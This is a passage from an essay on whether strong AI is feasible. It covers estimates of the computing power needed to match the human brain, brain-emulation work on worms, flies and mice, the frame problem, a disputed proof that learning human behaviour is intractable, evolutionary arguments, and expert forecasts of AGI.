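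The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and arrived at 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. His range starts lower because he assumes that each neuron sends only 0.1 to 1 signals a second, whereas some older estimates assumed 100. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 signals a second from every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

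The low figure of one operation per signal assumes that each synapse has a fixed strength, which the computer adds to the receiving neuron's voltage. But a signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher estimated that reproducing this takes 40 operations. Carlsmith raised that to 100 to allow for things he might have missed. The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A simple model of firing takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 a second for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200, or 10^17 a second for the same number of neurons.

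Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do the brain's work, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are necessary at under 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

### Chips, memory and 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, can do roughly 5 × 10^15 operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough, and it draws up to about 1,400 watts. At full speed, the estimates work out as follows (the last row comes from a study of single neurons described below):

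| Operations per second | Blackwell Ultra chips | Power | Compared with a brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 0.002 | 3 watts | A seventh |
| 10^15 | 0.2 | 280 watts | 14 times |
| 10^17 | 20 | 28 kilowatts | 1,400 times |
| 2 × 10^21 | 400,000 | 560 megawatts | 28 million times |

Even the figure in the last row could be reached. The 400,000 chips that Jensen Huang said were coming could just about do 2 × 10^21 operations a second if they were all Blackwell Ultras, though they would need a large power station.

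But chips rarely run at full speed, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. They estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, or 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole mouse brain. A Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven chips to hold a mouse brain. If human neurons needed no more memory than mouse neurons, the 86 billion in a human brain would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, even if twenty could do the arithmetic.

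Carlsmith mentions an earlier brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### How the estimate could be too low

The standard estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a signal arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second. That takes 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second at one operation per update, and up to 10^20 at 100 operations per update.

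A larger doubt concerns what happens inside each neuron. Most signals arrive on its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, and signals on the same branch can strengthen or weaken each other before they reach the cell body. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured this complexity by how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random signals to a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict its voltage and the millisecond at which it would fire. A good match required five to eight layers. When they removed the model neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

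Carlsmith worked out the cost of a seven-layer version from an earlier draft of the study. To predict one millisecond, the network needs:

- 1,278 synapses × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million multiplications in the first layer
- 6 layers × 128 units × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 3.4 million in the others

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so each neuron takes about 18 million operations per millisecond, or 1.8 × 10^10 per second. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, or 20,000 times the top of the standard range. Using five layers or eight hardly changes this, because each layer after the first adds only about 6%.

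Human neurons may take more computing to simulate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that networks of the same size imitate human cortical neurons less accurately than rat ones. It attributes the difference to human neurons' larger dendritic trees and to steeper effects of the same NMDA receptors.

Still, 2 × 10^21 is probably too high. The network processes every synapse at every time step, although nearly all of them are silent. If each synapse received one signal a second, only about 45 of the 44,730 inputs to the first layer would be nonzero, so a program that skipped the zeros would save about 60% of the work. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical one. Only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex, and most of the rest are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a few inputs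 each. Counting the cortex alone gives 3 × 10^20. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought that a smaller network might be enough, and many tasks may not depend on the exact millisecond at which a neuron fires.

The brain's power use provides another check. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain did 2 × 10^21 operations a second and each erased four bits, it would need more than 20 watts. Neurons therefore can't be doing the network's arithmetic in the way a chip does it. Imitating a neuron with the network probably takes much more computation than the neuron itself does.

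### Why fewer operations might do

All these figures estimate an amount of computing that would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Some of the brain's work looks replaceable with simpler computation. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump clear of approaching objects, and its chemistry and electrical activity seem to carry out a few mathematical operations, such as taking a logarithm. A computer could do those operations directly, without simulating the cell. Machines not modelled on the brain may be able to use many such shortcuts.

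This argument can be taken too far, though. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce a rhythm that moves its muscles, and simple models reproduce the rhythm well. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that much of its biological detail helps it switch smoothly between ways of working, which most models can't do. Detail that seems unnecessary in one experiment may therefore matter in another. The computer scientist Paul Christiano also expected the brain's method to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks.

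### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, pieced together from slices of several worms. An ordinary home computer has enough speed and memory to simulate this nervous system. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project that had been working on a model since 2011, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

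BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, is based on measurements of a worm's wiring, cell shapes and brain activity. Its makers had electrical recordings to check their models of only five neurons, so they inferred the properties of the others from neurons with similar functions. They tuned the connections until the simulated activity resembled the recorded activity. The model has 136 neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food when its supply runs out, and learns to avoid smells that have come with harm.

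The map leaves out a great deal. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the mapped wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. No simulation yet includes the worm's neuropeptides, a family of more than 300 signalling molecules.

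Some researchers have tried to learn the brain's dynamics from recordings of its activity alone, without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on brain activity from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about the next 20 seconds of activity. By their scaling trend, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Work on the worm is strong evidence that a wiring diagram and a fast computer are not enough to emulate a brain. It is weaker evidence that emulation is hopeless, because good methods for recording and activating neurons in a moving worm are recent, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

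### A whole fly brain

The most impressive result so far comes from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated an entire adult fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. (Philip Shiu is also one of the authors of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.)

They used a very simple type of neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which steadily leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, each signal adds 3, and half of any voltage above rest leaks away every 10 milliseconds. Three signals at once add 9, so the neuron fires. If the same signals arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches only 3, then 4.5, then 5.25,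 so the neuron does not fire.

The wiring came from electron microscope images of a real fly. The researchers also used predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. They assumed nearly everything else, including that all neurons have the same threshold and leak, and that more synapses between two neurons mean a stronger effect. The model leaves out learning and hunger.

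Even so, the model made accurate predictions. When Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly identified neurons that respond to those tastes and that a real fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the researchers tested this by activating the neurons with light in living flies and observing their behavior. The model predicted how different tastes interact. Activating its touch-sensing neurons also activated a small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

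These are good tests, because nobody had tuned the connections one by one to produce the right answers. But the model had no body, its output was the firing of simulated neurons, and a person had to decide which sensory neurons to switch on. Feeding and grooming also suit this method, because the routes from sense organ to muscle are fairly short. A real male fly changes how he courts after a female rejects him, which a model with fixed connections can't do.

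Work since then has mostly improved the wiring map. In 2025, Berg and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, with about 166,000 neurons in total. Because the map includes both parts, researchers can trace a route from the eyes to the legs. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) followed the wiring from touch-sensitive bristles on the fly's head and found that the circuits are arranged by the bristles' position. This helps explain how a fly aims its legs at a spot that has been touched. Researchers could test a future model by checking whether its simulated legs go to the right place.

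### A cubic millimetre of mouse

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest piece mapped so far, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. That piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons.

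This piece is special because the researchers recorded its activity in the living mouse before slicing and imaging it. They showed the mouse natural videos and measured the responses of more than 70,000 neurons, so they can compare what a neuron does with what it connects to. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. Rules like this could help modellers guess what a neuron does from its connections alone.

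*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes an artificial network trained on the recorded responses. Given a video, it predicts how the mouse's neurons will respond, including to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. But it doesn't model the mouse's synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches the outputs without reproducing what causes them. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up.

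The mouse work produced no behaviour, and none could be expected, because a cubic millimetre of visual cortex has no muscles to control and most of the neurons it exchanges signals with are outside the sample.

### From wiring to a human brain

Wiring predicts some behaviour in zebrafish as well as in flies. Vishwanathan and colleagues used about 3,000 neurons from one young zebrafish to build a simple model of the circuit that holds its eyes in position. This circuit keeps the same kind of running total as the human brainstem. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 fish. It's reasonable to expect more such successes as the wiring maps improve.

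Emulating a human brain would first require mapping it. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's. If the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, the total would be about $50 billion, which governments could afford. The images would fill at least 2 billion one-terabyte drives before compression.

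The next problem is harder to solve with money, because a map of a dead brain doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. Modellers fill that gap with recordings from living animals, but nobody has yet recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal, including the worm. The record in mice is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain, and physical limits will probably prevent recordings of whole mammal brains for a long time. Researchers would therefore have to infer what human neurons do from their shape, chemistry and connections. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and want to solve it first in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can check the answers. They also say that nobody knows which biological details an emulation can safely leave out.

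Finally, an emulation of a person would have to keep changing. Human synapses grow, shrink and disappear over seconds to years as people learn. The fly model has nothing comparable. If engineers copied a nurse's brain perfectly but froze the strengths of its connections, the copy might still know everything she knew about dressing a wound, but it would be unlikely to remember a new patient's name the next morning. It would therefore fail the test of lasting memory that GPT-5 failed in 2025.

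## Could such a machine be found by programming or learning?

Nobody can yet copy a human brain, so anyone who wants a program for strong AI has to write it or have a machine learn it. A suitable program may exist but be out of reach, as a program that plays Go perfectly is. Feasibility therefore depends on whether people could find the program with the resources they could have. The failure of one method does not show that every method will fail, nor does fast progress on some tasks show that the rest will soon follow.

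### Writing the rules by hand

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes Simon's prediction that the range of problems they could handle would soon be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon and Newell also expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

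Their optimism came from programs like the Logic Theorist, whose symbols and rules programmers had written out. From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this approach would fail because most human skill and common sense doesn't consist of rules. A learner driver may follow a rule such as changing into third gear at 20 miles an hour. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the hill and the ice without consulting any rule, rather than following the same rule faster. If she did rely on rules, she would need other rules for when to apply each one, and more rules for when to apply those, so at some point she would have to respond without a rule.

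This is a good argument against trying to write down everything an expert knows, but a weaker one against computers, because a skilled response could result from computations that no one, including the driver, can put into words. A neural network also responds without looking up rules about hills and ice, although every step of its computation is arithmetic.

Programmers met a related difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Suppose a robot keeps track of 1,000 facts and can perform 100 actions. It needs rules for what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, since the robot can't deduce by logic alone that painting a door won't move it. That could take up to 100,000 rules, nearly all of them about facts that an action doesn't change. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to manage with about one rule per fact. Under each rule, a fact is true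 after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action didn't make it false. But someone still has to list everything that could make each fact true or false.

Philosophers use "frame problem" for the harder problem of knowing what is relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and started on the next proof. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room identifying thousands of consequences to ignore.

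Fodor's example of the wet kitchen floor raises the same problem, because almost any belief could turn out to matter and there is no time to check them all. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter it by hand. After decades of work and millions of statements, Cyc still had nothing like an ordinary person's common sense.

### What language models changed

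A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, without anyone giving it rules about wagons. People who write about wagons mostly mention what matters. When the model produces a word, it uses the learned numbers to give each earlier word in view a weight. It calculates these weights all together, so it never has to prove that the colour of the walls doesn't matter.

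A model that solves Dennett's puzzle may just have learned the answer from Dennett's writing. GPT-6 Astra's ability to work out unpublished games with unstated rules is better evidence, because it requires noticing what matters on the screen. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about hand-written rules, but the frame problem no longer looks like a barrier to computers in general.

Roitblat thinks people still do the difficult part. They choose the training data, the number of layers, the training task and often the wording of the prompt, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. He doubts that current models can solve new insight problems, in which the solver has to see the problem in a different way. His example asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard when two opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take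 a person far too long, since a complete board can be covered in more than 12 million ways. But each domino covers a black square and a red one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. Roitblat says that a model can repeat this solution from the web, but couldn't find a solution that nobody had published.

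Astra's near-perfect score on very difficult mathematics problems is hard to reconcile with that, because mathematicians wrote the problems specially for the test. His point about human help is stronger for whole projects, where someone has to decide which problem is worth solving and what would count as success. But people don't design their own brains either, and adults choose most of a child's early lessons. Under the performance standard, only what the finished machine can do matters, but if it needs an expert to write its prompts, part of the performance belongs to the expert.

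### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is computation and that a suitable program exists, but claim to prove that finding it by learning from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Each increase of 1 in n doubles the second number.

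They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, so the fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The description of the situation is n bits long. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². Guessing would succeed 1% of the time, so Dr. Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. The method doesn't have to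 find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one isn't negligible.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are now strings x, each paired with a single bit y, and one of these is guaranteed to be true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right y.
- No program of at most k bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

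The task is to tell which, and encryption shows why this can be hard. Suppose y is one bit of an encrypted version of x, made with a secret 256-bit key. A short program that contains the key always predicts y correctly. To someone without the key, the bits look like coin tosses, and trying every key could take 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

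The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and give the data to the method.
3. Test the resulting program on new data. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program is right noticeably more than half the time, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.
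5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible. So there is no fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They therefore reject the claim that AGI is inevitable.

### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

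Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's problem was to learn human behaviour, but the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including an encryption program. A method good at learning human behaviour might be useless at learning encrypted bits, and then step 4 would give wrong answers. The proof works if the method has to succeed with every such source, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

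He points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, because the mathematics doesn't change when picture labels replace human behaviour. Yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The reasoning would also imply that even learning to separate bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

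Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. The network that learned ImageNet checked every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which works because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph.

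Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. They could argue that human behaviour includes every kind of pattern, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy anticipates this and answers that such a person writes down the intermediate steps, and a learner who sees those steps may have a much easier task. Matching people also doesn't require learning what they can't learn, and a person who sees only the encrypted bits can't work out the key either.

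I think this objection defeats the proof as a result about strong AI. The objection doesn't show that learning human abilities is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Nobody has described human behaviour precisely enough to prove that.

A child acquires most ordinary adult abilities in about twenty years, so learning them can't be intractable for every learner. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with a human brain, and that evolution had no target to match when it produced one, since whatever our ancestors turned into would have counted as human. That is a fair answer, but an engineer may also start with a machine with a lot of built-in structure. We then need to know how hard it is to find the right structure.

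### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced a suitable structure without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec and David Chalmers both concluded that engineers, who have foresight, could probably do the same before long. Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds and bats had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two forms of the argument. One is that engineers might repeat evolution on a computer, and the other is that evolution's success might show that the problem isn't extremely difficult, whatever method they use.

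Repeating evolution would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive in the world's animals at any time, based on 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each and ten times as many neurons once other animals are included. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would then take

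10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom's own range, from simpler to more detailed models, is 10^31 to 10^44, though the figures they list seem to put the lower end at about 10^34. Even Huang's 400,000 chips, at 2 × 10^21 operations a second, would need about 5 × 10^15 years to do the work of that one year. Engineers could take shortcuts, since much of evolution went into things other than intelligence, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether this would reduce the work by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

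The other form doesn't need this computing power, but it does assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. We can't infer that from our own existence alone, just as we can't learn how hard a lottery is to win by surveying only the winners. Anyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether it evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000.

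Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people God creates, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the effect of the room number and leaves the odds even.

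If we add the self-indication assumption, easy evolution becomes far more likely, because it would produce so many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that this would outweigh even evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, so we would be very confident in easy evolution before examining any fossils. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence either way, so we need evidence that our existence doesn't guarantee.

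Clever animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us. We could have existed without clever octopuses, so their cleverness suggests that evolving these abilities from a simple nervous system isn't extremely hard. But nervous systems themselves may have been unlikely to evolve, and an octopus's kind of intelligence may not lead to ours.

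The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how many hard steps intelligence required. An evolutionary step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n hard steps and they all happen while the planet is habitable, the chance that they finish within a fraction f of that period is about f^n. If Earth will have been habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion still to come, f is 0.8. The chance of finishing as early as we did is then 0.8^7, or 21%, for seven hard steps, and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. Our early arrival is therefore strong evidence against a hundred hard steps, but not against one or two, and a single sufficiently hard step would make intelligence extremely rare.

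Engineers may not need the luck that evolution had, because copying a solution is much easier than finding one by guessing. Language models already copy from people by learning from what they write. This works less well for whatever people can't write down, which may include how a brain keeps learning.

### Fast progress and a missing ability

In May 2025, leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95%, so the low scores in 2025 did not mean that such puzzles were beyond this kind of system.

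In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) respond to rising scores by pointing to leaked test material, badly made tests and developers who aim for the score. These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, especially one a developer reports for its own model. They are less convincing as an explanation of all the progress, because Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3 games that nobody outside the test had seen.

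A better reason for caution is that progress on one ability may be weak evidence of progress on another. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 more than double GPT-4's total score, but both models scored zero for storing memories. The underlying problem is continual learning, which means learning from new experience over time without losing what one already knows.

A tiny network for deciding whether a customer gets a discount shows why this is hard. Its output is a × (is a customer) + b × (is a regular), where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a and b start at 0.

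| Training so far | a | b | Output for a regular | Output for a new customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulars get a discount (output should be 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then: new customers don't (output should be 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both lessons mixed together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second lesson half erases the first, because both depend on the value of a. Training on a mixture of the two avoids this, but a large model would have to review a lot of old material every time it learned something new. Developers can instead let a model keep notes, but notes probably help less with learning skills than with remembering names. Nothing in the argument so far shows that the problem is insoluble, and brains do solve it. But nobody can use scores on tests that don't require a solution to predict when one will be found.

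### What experts expect

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because researchers are asked different questions. In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. Because the question covered only current approaches, a researcher could give that answer and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years.

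The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report used the demanding definition described earlier, which requires a machine to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Respondents gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median estimate of the year this would happen, if it does, was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the practised forecasters. The experts' answers suggest a chance of very roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), although medians from different questions don't strictly combine like that.

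Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he put it two to three years away. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. The article doesn't give the interviewer's exact question or the definition of AGI he had in mind. He knows more than most people about what the newest systems can do, but his company also sells them, and he has acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments and the public to take AI more seriously. In April he named continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems still to solve, so his date depends on solving them quickly.

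He also said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Someone who expects to move a forecast closer next year should move it now, so repeated changes in the same direction suggest his earlier forecasts were too cautious or recent successes have impressed him too much. Experts have made both kinds of mistake. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was thirty years too early, while AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players at least a decade sooner than many researchers had expected.

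None of these forecasts is quite about strong AI. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes occupations that are mainly physical, and neither the AAAI question nor Hassabis's estimate specifies a machine that could thread a needle or comfort a grieving friend.
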